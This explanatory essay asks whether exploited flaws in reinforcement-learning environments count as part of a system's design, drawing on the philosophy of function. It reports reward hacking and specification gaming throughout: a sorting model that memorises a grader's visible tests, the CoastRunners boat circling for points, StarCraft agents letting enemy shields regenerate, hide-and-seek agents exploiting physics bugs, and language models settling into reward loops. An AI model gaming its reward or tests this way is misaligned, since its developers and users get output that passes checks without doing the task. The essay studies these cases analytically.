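# Whether flaws in a reinforcement learning environment are part of the designed objective

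## How a training environment sets a task, and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a score, and a training procedure then adjusts the system to make whatever scored well more likely. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go, control robots and write software. The system gets no worked answers to copy, so training teaches it about the task only through the environment. The environment is everything the system interacts with during training: the simulated world, its rules, the surrounding software and whatever computes the score.

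Training environments contain mistakes, such as a bug in a simulator or a test that is too easy to pass, and training sometimes produces a system that scores well by exploiting them. The training procedure rewarded this behaviour and nothing in the system has broken, though its makers tend to call it cheating or a malfunction. Whether the mistake is part of the designed objective depends partly on how that term is defined. The answer also matters in practice, because people predict what a machine will do next from what they think it was designed to do.

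### Policy, state, action, reward

The system chooses what to do using a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on the current situation. At any moment the environment is in some *state*. The policy picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*, and the cycle repeats. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive rewards for moves that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in the sink, and negative rewards for breaking the mug.

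Textbooks write such a set-up as a *Markov decision process*, M = (S, A, P, R). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P holds the transition rules: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function, and R(s, a) is the number that comes back. The value of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …]

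Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as finding a policy that maximises total reward. Many versions give later rewards slightly less weight. Training often stops short of the maximum. The algorithm runs the policy many times, compares the rewards and makes the actions that did better more likely. It can only strengthen behaviour that the policy has tried, and it strengthens an action that earned its reward for a bad reason just as much as one that earned it for a good reason.

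### The environment as it runs and as its makers meant it

M is the environment as it actually runs. Its makers had another one in mind, M* = (S, A, P*, R*), in which the simulated world behaves as they expect and the reward goes to what they want. A flaw is a difference between M and M*, whether in P, R or both. An exploit is behaviour that earns reward by using a flaw.

Hardly anyone writes M* down. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) did so in *AI Safety Gridworlds* for a set of small test environments built at DeepMind. Each has a visible reward R and a hidden "performance function" R* that captures what the designers want. They add that in real problems R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wishes for, and even the designer has no direct access to it. This is a weakness in the notation, because people have no settled intention about parts of their environment they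 have never thought about, and M* is undefined there.

Suppose a language model is being trained to write programs that sort any list of numbers into ascending order. The grader, the program that turns behaviour into a score, runs each submission on three fixed lists, (3, 1, 2), (9, 4) and (5, 8, 5, 1), which the model can see. The reward R is 1 if all three outputs are right and 0 otherwise. One submission sorts any list it is given. Another checks which of the three lists it has received and prints a stored answer. R is flawed because it gives both submissions a 1. R* does not have this flaw, since it rewards only programs that sort every list and so gives the first submission a 1 and the second a 0.

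Suppose that before training the model writes the genuine routine in 10 percent of its attempts, the memorising program in 5 percent and a broken program in the other 85 percent. After each round, a very simple training rule doubles the weight of whatever earned reward, then rescales the weights so that the chances add up to 100 percent. After ten rounds, the genuine routine is at 66 percent, the memorising program at 33 percent and the broken programs at about half a percent. Training has made the memorising program more than six times as common. Further rounds won't change the two-to-one ratio between the genuine routine and the memorising program, because the rule doubles the weight of both. If the model had begun with the opposite ratio, it would have ended up mostly memorising. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that some tests in real training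 sets for coding models also accept wrong code.

In the sorting example, the flaw moves into P if the submitted program can overwrite the file where the grader keeps its expected answers. The makers assumed that file was fixed, so trying to overwrite it changes nothing in M* but changes the state in M, where the unaltered scoring rule then rewards wrong output. Dharna and colleagues similarly divide their anecdotes into flawed reward signals and badly constrained environments, but they call the boundary fuzzy. The sorting example supports this, since the makers could lock the file (a repair to P) or deduct points for touching it (a repair to R).

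### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described objectives that a system can "game" with solutions that are literally valid but miss the designer's intent. The common term is now *specification gaming*. In the DeepMind essay *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student rewarded for good homework copies someone else's. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for specification gaming by systems trained on a reward, though it covers two phenomena that do not always occur together in recent language models.

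*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the term its first formal definition. Let J(π) be a policy's total under the visible reward and J*(π) its total under the true one. The two rewards form a *hackable* pair if there are policies π and π′ with J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′), so that switching from π to π′ raises the visible score and lowers the true one. The rewards in the sorting task with three tests are hackable because a model that sorts properly nine times in ten and fails once has a lower visible score, but a higher true one, than a model that memorises every time. Skalse and colleagues proved that once every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable in principle. The theorem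 shows that such a switch exists among the possible policies, but it does not establish how likely training is to find it. It also holds P fixed, so it covers a simulator bug only if the bug is redescribed as a reward that fails to penalise the bug's use.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter test, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the visible reward does worse on the true reward than some baseline policy did. In the sorting example, the share of genuine routines rose from 10 to 66 percent. With the untrained model as the baseline, no reward hacking took place by this test, even though a third of the finished model's programs are fakes.

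### The boat that did not race

The best-known exploit comes from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game about a motorboat race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

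The trained agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and kept knocking over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

This flaw is hard to assign to R or P alone. OpenAI did not report a bug in the game, and the mismatch arose when the researchers used the score as the reward, which points to R. But Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been arranged a little differently or if there had been no lagoon. The same R would have been harmless in a different P. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) likewise depicts the game as one in which true and observed reward agree along most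 routes and differ only in the loop.

Leike and colleagues rebuilt the problem as a five-by-five grid, small enough to check by hand. A track of eight squares runs round a central wall, and four of the squares carry arrows pointing clockwise. Every step loses the agent 1 point, and entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction earns 3. A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, for 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off a single arrow takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, or 4 points in eight steps. Both behaviors get the same visible reward, but the hidden measure, which counts net clockwise motion, gives no credit for stepping back and forth. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid way to get reward, which it cannot learn from R alone.

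Later experiments on the grid show how much of the behaviour comes from the reward. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which agents trained on the true return behaved well but an agent trained only on the visible reward discovered the exploit by itself. This result is good evidence against blaming the learning algorithm.

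The reward alone does not explain what a model does, because two models given the same reward can behave differently. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a text version of the grid, without training them on it or describing the goal. GPT-5-mini ended up in the two-square shuffle, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps. Qwen3 averaged 24 points of visible reward over 50 steps, close to the maximum of 25 calculated above, and GPT-5-mini averaged 9. The shuffle was not the reason for GPT-5-mini's lower score, since shuffling earns as many points as racing; in an episode that the paper charts, the model settled into the shuffle only after step 36. When Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, across several of the miniature worlds, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened.

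### Success or failure

Krakovna and colleagues describe two attitudes to such cases. Their main example is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the arm flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. Someone developing learning algorithms sees this as a good sign, because the algorithm found a novel way to reach the objective it was given, and considers the loophole unimportant. Someone who wants stacked bricks sees a failure, but blames the description of the task rather than the algorithm.

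Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the task description. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They trace this to wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics, and note that such assumptions often concern details the designer never considered. They also concede that an unexpected solution does not prove there is a flaw. Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, astonished experts and was as unforeseen as the flipped brick, but it was welcome. They place both on one spectrum and offer no objective way to distinguish them.

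*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, which the robot should interpret in light of the environment she wrote it for. In the paper's test, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and preferring dirt paths to grass, in a training world that contains no lava. A robot that takes this reward literally can behave identically in that world to one that infers which true rewards would have made it a sensible choice there. In a world with lava, the literal robot drives straight through it, while the other goes round because the written reward gives no evidence about how the designer values lava.

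So there are two candidates for "the design". The *intended design* is the task and environment as their makers meant them to be, M*. The *implemented design* is the task and environment as they actually run, M, flaws included. Anyone who predicts a system's behaviour from its design, a habit that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the design stance, has to pick one. Whether the flaws belong to the designed objective turns on that choice, and four questions put the candidates to work on any particular case:

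1. Who, if anyone, intended the flaw?
2. Did training reward its use?
3. What do the intended and the implemented design each predict in the same environment, in a repaired one and in a new one?
4. What happened?

Nobody at OpenAI intended the CoastRunners boat to circle the lagoon, but training rewarded it heavily for doing so. In the unchanged game the boat circled, as the implemented design predicts, rather than racing, as the intended design predicts. The trained boat's behavior is harder to predict in a repaired game, where targets stay down once hit. The implemented design predicts that a boat trained there from scratch would not learn to circle, but the boat already trained on the flawed game might head for the finish or keep circling in empty water on its first run. The trained boat's behavior in a new racing game would be just as hard to predict, and OpenAI reported neither test.

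## What it means for a system to be designed to do something

The CoastRunners boat followed the implemented design but not the intended one. Whether it did what it was designed to do depends on what "designed" means. Philosophers have several incompatible accounts of this, most of them developed for examples like typewriters, hearts and frogs. The accounts also differ in how much they help predict what a system will do next.

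### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, that someone playing chess against a computer might use to predict its next move.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts a machine's behavior from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, an opponent could trace the electricity through every circuit until the machine printed its move. Nobody would, because there are too many variables, but people readily take this stance when something has obviously gone wrong, such as when the computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in. A physical prediction fails only if the predictor has the facts or the physics wrong.

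Someone who takes the *design stance* predicts what a machine will do from its design, without considering its physics. For example, an opponent who knows a computer's program can predict its move by following the instructions by hand. The predictor divides the machine into parts by function, and these parts can be as large as a strategy generator or as small as a transistor. The prediction assumes that each part performs its function, so it fails if something breaks. A typist who expects a bell to ring near the margin also takes the design stance.

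The *intentional stance* ignores the program as well. The computer's opponent works out the best move, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to play it. This assumes that the computer works as designed and that its design is optimal, so a weakness in the design can make the prediction wrong even when nothing has broken. The prediction can also fail when there is no single best move given those goals and that information. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. Predicting a neural network from the design stance is even harder for the engineers who train it, because nobody wrote the instructions it follows.

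Suppose the programmer of a chess computer mistypes a number, so that the program values a bishop at 6 points instead of 3 and a rook at the usual 5. An opponent who expects good chess will be surprised when the machine gives up a rook for a bishop, but one who follows the program as written will predict it. The computer still runs its program correctly, so in Dennett's scheme the error is a weakness in the design rather than a malfunction, and the design stance can predict the effects of only the first. This favours counting flaws as part of the design, but only if "the design" means the program as it runs. Someone working from the programmer's notes, which value the bishop at 3, would predict the wrong move.

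Dennett allows one exception to his rule that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. Manufacturers sometimes build a thing to fail after a certain time, and then malfunctioning "in one sense becomes a part of its proper functioning". A light bulb built to burn out after a thousand hours meets its specification when it stops working for its buyer. Among the flaws of training environments, the exception covers only those that somebody put there on purpose, such as a loophole that researchers plant to see whether a model will use it. It does not cover the lagoon in CoastRunners, which nobody put there for that reason.

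The intentional stance predicts poorly in the sorting task with three visible tests, because its prediction depends on which goal we ascribe to the model, and the model's record on those tests can't settle that. If the goal is to pass, the genuine routine and the memorising program work equally well, so the stance gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. If the goal is to sort, only the genuine routine works.

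### Functions from the designer or from the predictor

Dennett leaves it unclear whether the design stance involves a designer. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, point out that he often treats designers' intentions as irrelevant, as when someone props a door open with an old flat-iron or anchors a boat with a mainframe computer. Yet he talks about knowing how the chess computer was designed, and when he turns to organisms he treats "Mother Nature" as the designer. They propose replacing his design stance with two stances.

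In the *intentional designer stance*, the predictor assumes that a rational agent with goals and beliefs gave the thing its purpose and gave its parts their functions. In the *teleological design stance*, the predictor assigns the purpose and functions without assuming anything about a designer. Vermaas and colleagues illustrate the second stance with a gas explosion. Investigators find that a light switch gave off a spark and conclude that it "functioned as a detonator". This description helps explain the explosion, though nobody supposes that an agent designed the switch to set off gas.

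The two stances differ in the same way on the CoastRunners boat. Under the intentional designer stance, the boat's function is to race, and circling is a failure. Someone who takes the teleological stance can treat the boat as a machine for collecting points, and then even the timing of its turns makes sense.

But investigators call the switch a detonator after the explosion, when they already know what it did. Someone free to assign a system any function can always find one that fits its past behaviour, and usually several. The boat's function could be to collect points, knock over targets, or circle in lagoons. These descriptions lead to the same predictions for the current game but different ones for a repaired game, where a prediction would be useful.

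Inferring a thing's purpose from what it is good at can also mislead. Vermaas and colleagues cite Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen's example of some Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper. The vessels could work as electrical cells, so judged by performance they look like batteries. A rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls, and that their makers used the metals in the belief that iron and copper protected the scrolls against divine terror. Only someone who considers the makers' beliefs will think of the second hypothesis.

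Makers' beliefs explain less about a trained network than about a hand-designed system. They can explain why OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, but not why the boat turns when it does, because no engineer chose that.

### Does a malfunction need someone's intentions?

Design-stance predictions assume that nothing malfunctions, so they depend on what counts as a malfunction. According to Vermaas and colleagues, Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1987 that what counts as a malfunction in an artefact depends on the intentions of its designers or users. A clock that runs ten minutes fast malfunctions because its designers or users wanted it to show the right time. Baker then considered organisms, which Dennett also treats as designed although nobody intended them.

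If malfunction depends on intentions in organisms as well as artefacts, then biological design presupposes a designer's mind. That contradicts Dennett's view that organisms get their design from natural selection, and it reduces the design stance to the intentional stance. If malfunction depends on intentions only in artefacts, then organisms and artefacts need separate treatment. Making malfunction independent of intentions in both would allow a uniform treatment, but Baker thought this would reduce the design stance to the physical stance. Vermaas and colleagues concede that splitting the design stance doesn't remove the dilemma, because Baker can raise it again for each part.

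A trained network is hard to place in Baker's division. People build it, as they build clocks, but a mindless procedure shapes its behaviour. If malfunction depends on what the engineers intended, a sorting model that memorises is malfunctioning, and the design stance does not help predict its behaviour because it sets malfunctions aside. If malfunction means only that a physical part has failed, the model is not malfunctioning, but neither is any other network on sound hardware, whatever it does.

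Ruth Millikan's theory of function suggests a possible solution, because it gives a standard for malfunction that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. *Naturalizing Intentionality* defines a thing's *proper functions* as, roughly, the effects that in the past accounted for the selection of its ancestors or of the things it was copied from. "Proper" means only that the function is the thing's own. Protective colouring has the function of hiding small animals from predators, even though predators eat most of them anyway. *Biofunctions* points out that a deaf ear still has the function of hearing because of what earlier ears did.

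On this view, a thing malfunctions when it fails to do what its predecessors were selected for doing. Its function depends on this history, whether or not anyone had a purpose in mind. Two physically identical objects could have different histories and so different functions, which means an object's present physical state doesn't settle its function. Baker might reply that history is physical too, but someone who relies on history to make predictions still knows something that inspecting the object would not reveal.

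### Engineers and training as designers

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan describes taking the design stance as expecting a thing to do the job it was designed to do. Someone who believes that an object on the ceiling is a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound when smoke reaches it, without knowing what is inside. The same method is riskier with a chess computer, because a computer built to win may still lose. The predictor also needs to know something about how it is supposed to win.

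Millikan's notion of proper function extends to training by reward. She counts behaviours that an animal learns by trial and error among the things that can have proper functions, because each repeats earlier behaviour that worked. Reinforcement learning follows the same pattern, since it strengthens an action because earlier instances of it were rewarded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that theorists of this school usually take functions to come from natural selection or a similar process. The *selected function* of a behaviour, which philosophers call its etiological function, is the effect for which a selection process kept it.

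Philosophers disagree about whether a design needs a designer. Matthew Ratcliffe, one of the critics whom Vermaas and colleagues discuss, argued in 2001 that nobody can see nature as designed without first imagining a designer. Millikan rejects this. Natural selection produces things that look like the work of a purposeful engineer, but nothing in the process resembles a belief or an inference, and biologists lose nothing by leaving such terms out. The same holds for a training algorithm. The doubling rule in the sorting example has no beliefs about sorting, yet it explains why the finished model writes so many programs that pass.

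A system's history helps predict its behaviour because accidents seldom repeat. Millikan imagines an organism that acquired fully rational dispositions purely by chance, and remarks that anyone who knew this would be foolish to expect it to keep behaving rationally. Similarly, if an agent triggers a bug once by accident, there is little reason to expect it to do so again, but there is good reason if training has reinforced the behaviour thousands of times, whether or not anyone wanted it.

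The engineers' purpose still counts on this account. Millikan holds that every artefact made for a purpose has that purpose among its proper functions, so one object can have functions from two sources. In her example, a liar who says that the bank is closed uses a form of words that survives in English because it often gives hearers true beliefs, but uses it to produce a false one. The sorting model is similar, since its makers built it to sort any list and training kept whatever passed three tests. It needn't have a single designer, and its two functions conflict where the grader has a flaw.

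The two functions are not equally useful for prediction, though. Engineers' intentions affect a policy only through their actions, such as choosing the starting model, writing the grader or throwing away a run that went badly. If the makers of the sorting model had read its programs and discarded every version that memorised, their intention would have become part of the selection process.

Even a selected function may not amount to design. In *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, Allen and Bekoff argue that natural design requires a history in which selection progressively modified a structure so that it performed its function better. Scratching fleas is one function of dogs' paws, in their example, but the paws aren't designed for it unless they have been specially adapted to the job.

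By that standard, the memorising program has a function but was not designed for it, because the doubling rule made the program more common without changing it. The boat, however, timed its turns to meet the targets as they reappeared, which suggests that training refined the manoeuvre through many small adjustments. If so, the loop in the lagoon was designed in Allen and Bekoff's sense, although not by an engineer.

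### Functions from intended use

Others would base a system's function on what people use it for, rather than on its training history. This is hard to apply to a network's internal parts, because nobody writes them by hand. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of an opaque network have no functions derived from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, listed under Iwan Williams's name in the July 2026 conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, replies to this argument (ESPP, 2026).

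Williams says that an AI system has a *deployment function* to do X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training consisted of predicting the next word. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the function of the whole, even if nobody knows about it. Williams gives the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so Williams argues that forming the plates was a function of the minerals.

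The paper is about what the internal states of AI models represent, but the definition also applies to exploits. Suppose some part of the sorting model copies the visible answers into the programs it writes. If people use the model to produce programs that sort any list, this part doesn't contribute to that use. It therefore has no deployment function and can't malfunction by failing to perform one. The model as a whole still fails at its job, even though no part of it is malfunctioning.

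Williams prefers deployment functions partly because researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to know how a model does the tasks people now give it, which may differ from the roles that training stabilised. This is a good reason to judge a system by its deployment function, but that function is a weak basis for forecasting what the system will do, because changing a model's use doesn't change its policy. If a company puts the sorting model into a spreadsheet, the model acquires the function of sorting, but a third of its programs are still fakes. The function also varies with the user. If a student uses the same model to get past a homework checker that runs the same three tests, its function is to pass those tests, and the memorising program is a success.

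### Selection of and selection for

A selection process also keeps many traits that did not help their bearers get selected. Elliott Sober's distinction between *selection of* and *selection for* separates these from the traits that did help. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are on average fitter than those that lack it, and selection for the trait when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better.

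The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Every animal with one of these traits has the other. According to Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, selection spread both traits through the population, but it was selection for pumping only. He first illustrated the point with a toy, which *From Toys to Games* describes as a stack of platforms whose holes get narrower towards the base, with balls of different sizes and colours inside. If all the smallest balls are the same colour, balls of that colour collect at the bottom, but only because they are small.

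Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that when two traits always occur together, a mindless process can't distinguish them, so there is no fact about which one it selected for. Sober replies that this is a causal fact, which experiments can uncover. For example, a biologist could muffle an animal's heart while it keeps pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the sound, and see which change kills the animal. Engineers can run such experiments more easily, because they can edit a policy or a grader and repeat the training.

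In the sorting example, the genuine routine starts at 10 percent of attempts and the memorising program at 5 percent. Programs that sort every list earn an average reward of 1. The others average 5/90, or about 0.06, because memorisers make up 5 of the remaining 90 percentage points. There is plainly selection of generality, the ability to sort any list. After ten rounds, nearly all the programs that lack generality are memorisers, and their average reward has risen to about 0.98. No individual program has changed, but the advantage of generality has shrunk from 0.94 to 0.02.

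The reward did not depend on generality. The longest of the three test lists has four numbers, so the genuine sorting routine would still score 1 if an engineer sabotaged it to fail on every list of five or more. Selection was for correct output on those three lists. It favoured the routine's sorting method over broken programs because the method produced that output, and it favoured the memorising program's stored answers for the same reason, but it never favoured either over the other. The ability to sort a fifth number is a by-product, like the thump of the heart, so the genuine program and the memorising one have the same selected function.

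The boat's fires fit the same pattern. OpenAI did not report that catching fire earned points, so training presumably selected boats that burned without selecting for burning. Training did not select for cheating as such either. If OpenAI had wanted a boat that circled in the lagoon, the same game and reward would have produced the same boat, and nobody would have said there was a flaw.

What a process selects for depends on the environment, and Sober insists that any law about selection must account for it. Suppose the makers repair the grader after the tenth round by adding a long list that is hidden from the model and drawn afresh each time. Memorising programs now score 0. Ten more rounds of doubling cut their share from 33 percent to about one in 2,000, and the ability to handle unseen lists now helps programs score. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, many theorists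 define a trait's function by the effect that explains its selection in the recent past. On that definition, the repair gradually changes the function of the genuine routine, even though the routine itself stays the same.

### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers have argued for decades about frogs that try to eat lead pellets. Frogs flick out their tongues at almost anything that crosses their view at the right speed and distance, which in nature is usually a fly but in experiments can be a small lead pellet. In *A Tale of Two Froggies*, Allen considers whether the signal from the frog's eye to its brain means "food" or "food or pellet". When there were no pellets around, both messages would have triggered the tongue on exactly the same occasions, so evolution seems to give no reason to prefer the first and no grounds for saying that the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

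Allen thinks the pellets are a distraction. They didn't exist when the reflex evolved, and if merely possible objects counted towards the signal's meaning, nobody could finish listing them. But frogs are so undiscriminating that their ancestors almost certainly snapped at other things that weren't food, and whether a frog eats food or grit does affect natural selection. Millikan similarly argues that what matters is whatever made tongue flicks help frogs survive and reproduce, which wasn't a passing shadow or a black speck. She allows that it is vague whether the useful thing was a fly, nutrition, or some particular protein.

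An exploited bug differs from the pellet because it was present while training shaped the behaviour, and exploiting it earned reward. The reappearing targets in the lagoon gave the boat points every time it hit them, so they play the same role for the boat as flies do for the frog. If some ponds had contained nourishing pellets, and frogs had thrived by eating them, nobody would call those frogs mistaken. The pellet's true counterpart is something new that a system meets after learning its behaviour in one environment, and that triggers the same behaviour but earns no reward.

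The flaw is still part of the environment rather than the agent. Similarly, a fly is part of the world that selected the frog's reflex, while the frog has a disposition to snap. The lagoon is part of the game, and the weak grader is part of the training set-up. The agent can have a disposition that earns reward because of them, and if training selected for that disposition, using the flaw is part of what training designed the agent to do.

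Millikan similarly distinguishes functions from the conditions they rely on, using a washing machine as her example. Its makers designed it to wash clothes while standing on a level floor, in ordinary gravity, on a supply of about 110 volts, but supplying the voltage isn't one of its functions. Something that depends on such conditions may fail without them even if nothing is wrong with it, and a washing machine on a tilting floor will keep running its spin cycle. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid relied on the simulator's faulty physics as the washing machine relies on a level floor. With correct physics, it might well make the same motions and get nowhere.

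Behaviour can follow from a design even though nobody foresaw or chose it. Dennett discussed a chess program that tended to bring its queen out early, though it contained no instruction to do so. Millikan comments that if the habit follows logically from the program, the computer was designed to do it, just as her digestive system was designed to digest french fries, though it wasn't separately selected for that. A merely causal by-product, such as people flattening the carpets they walk on, doesn't count as designed.

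The same reasoning applies to the boat, but the result depends on what the design was. The rules of CoastRunners and the choice of score as reward together entail that well-timed circling outscores an average human player. Circling is therefore part of the design if the design was "score as much as possible in this game", just as digesting french fries is part of what the digestive system is designed to do, but not if the design was "win races". Millikan's test can be used to work out what a given design covers, but not to choose between the intended and the implemented design.

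A behaviour's selected function is a poor guide to what triggers it. The function of the frog's snap is to catch food, but someone who knew only that would wrongly expect the frog to ignore a pellet. Selection shapes the trigger only as precisely as the environment requires. In the lagoon, a boat that steered by its position and a boat that steered by the sight of the targets could have earned the same points, so training would not have favoured either. If the targets were then removed, the first boat would keep circling in empty water, while the second would go somewhere else. The function also does not determine what a system wants, since a system selected for earning reward need not desire reward.

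### Verdicts on the three-test example

The table shows how the accounts apply to the sorting model after ten rounds, when about 66 percent of its programs are genuine and 33 percent memorise. The last column covers the case where the makers then add a hidden list to the grader without telling the model or training it further.

| Account | Is memorising part of the design? | Prediction with the same three tests | Prediction with a hidden list added |
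|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Yes if the model's goal is to pass, no if it is to sort | Given the goal of passing, either program | Either program again, since the model doesn't know of the change |
| Intentional designer stance | No, because the makers wanted programs that sort any list | Genuine routines only, which is wrong for a third of the programs | Genuine routines only, with the same error |
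| Teleological design stance | Yes, if the predictor assigns the function of passing these tests | Programs that pass, of either type | Depends on whether the assigned function is to pass these tests or any test |
| Selected function | Yes, because training kept it for passing | Programs that pass, of either type | The same mixture as before, with the memorising programs now failing |
| Selected function with progressive modification | No: it has a function, but training never improved it | Programs that pass, of either type | The same mixture as before, with the memorising programs now failing |
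| Deployment function | No for people who use the model to sort, yes for someone who only wants to pass the tests | No forecast, only a standard; a third of the programs fall short if the use is sorting | No forecast, and the same standard |

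## StarCraft and hide-and-seek: bugs in a simulator

Real exploits are more complicated than the sorting model, because a game simulator has more parts and researchers often change several at once. But some of these researchers saw an exploit appear, decided whether it was a problem, and chose how to repair it. Their choices show how much the distinction between a flawed reward and a flawed world depends on the repair.

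### Two ways to avoid winning a battle

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, released in 2019, is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, the game's built-in AI controls the other, and the goal is to kill every enemy. In most of these battles, agents can hardly learn from wins and losses alone, so the benchmark also rewards them for damage and kills along the way, as *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains.

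Some units have shields that attackers must deplete before they can damage the unit's health. According to *SMAClite* (2023), a shield regenerates if the unit takes no damage for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that his agents learned to exploit this. When they could have killed an enemy, they repeatedly let its shields recover and then damaged it again.

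Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers patched this exploit, but another team's agents found it again in 2021. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a battle between three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which are stronger at close quarters. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every time. Later their reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The agents first learned the task their makers wanted, as the intended design would predict, then drifted away from it because the implemented design gave more reward for other behaviour.

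One line of the benchmark's code may have increased the reward for the exploit. *UneVEn* (2020) explains that the default reward adds up the change in the enemies' health and shields at each step, plus a bonus for kills, and then takes the absolute value to keep rewards positive. Suppose an attack takes 10 points off a shield, which then regains them. A rule that subtracted regained points would give a total reward of 0, and a rule that ignored them would give 10. The default rule gives 20 because it rewards the enemy's recovery as well as the damage. *UneVEn* suggests this as a possible reason why two standard algorithms did better on some maps without the absolute value. Whoever wrote the line did so deliberately, but presumably didn't intend to reward agents for letting their enemies heal.

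Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, recalls a second exploit from early experiments without the extra rewards for intermediate steps. Rewards were going up, and the team thought its agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw the units running out of the simulator's "field of control". StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent fighter, then took over the units, and the agents received the reward for what it achieved. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

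### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96. On each step after that, the hiders get 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The reward does not depend directly on the boxes or ramps.

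The agents nevertheless learned to use both. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games the hiders were building forts out of boxes, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders started dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.

In early versions of the arena, which had no outer boundary, the hiders also picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's findings, reports that they ran endlessly with a box only in rare cases. OpenAI's researchers added walls around the arena and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it. When they later removed the walls in a set of comparison runs, hiders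 playing alone sometimes ran away behind boxes again, and the arms race stopped after two stages.

Baker and colleagues expected the locked ramps to be the last development. But after about 380 million games, the seekers began to move a box next to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' fort. The researchers called this box surfing. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allows this even when the agent isn't touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it can move itself and the box together. OpenAI left this behavior in the simulator. The hiders eventually learned to prevent box surfing by locking every box before building their fort.

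Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that the simulator's contact physics forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers used ramps and walls to launch themselves into the air. OpenAI did not report a fix for either trick, though in a simpler version of the game it penalised agents for taking objects outside the arena.

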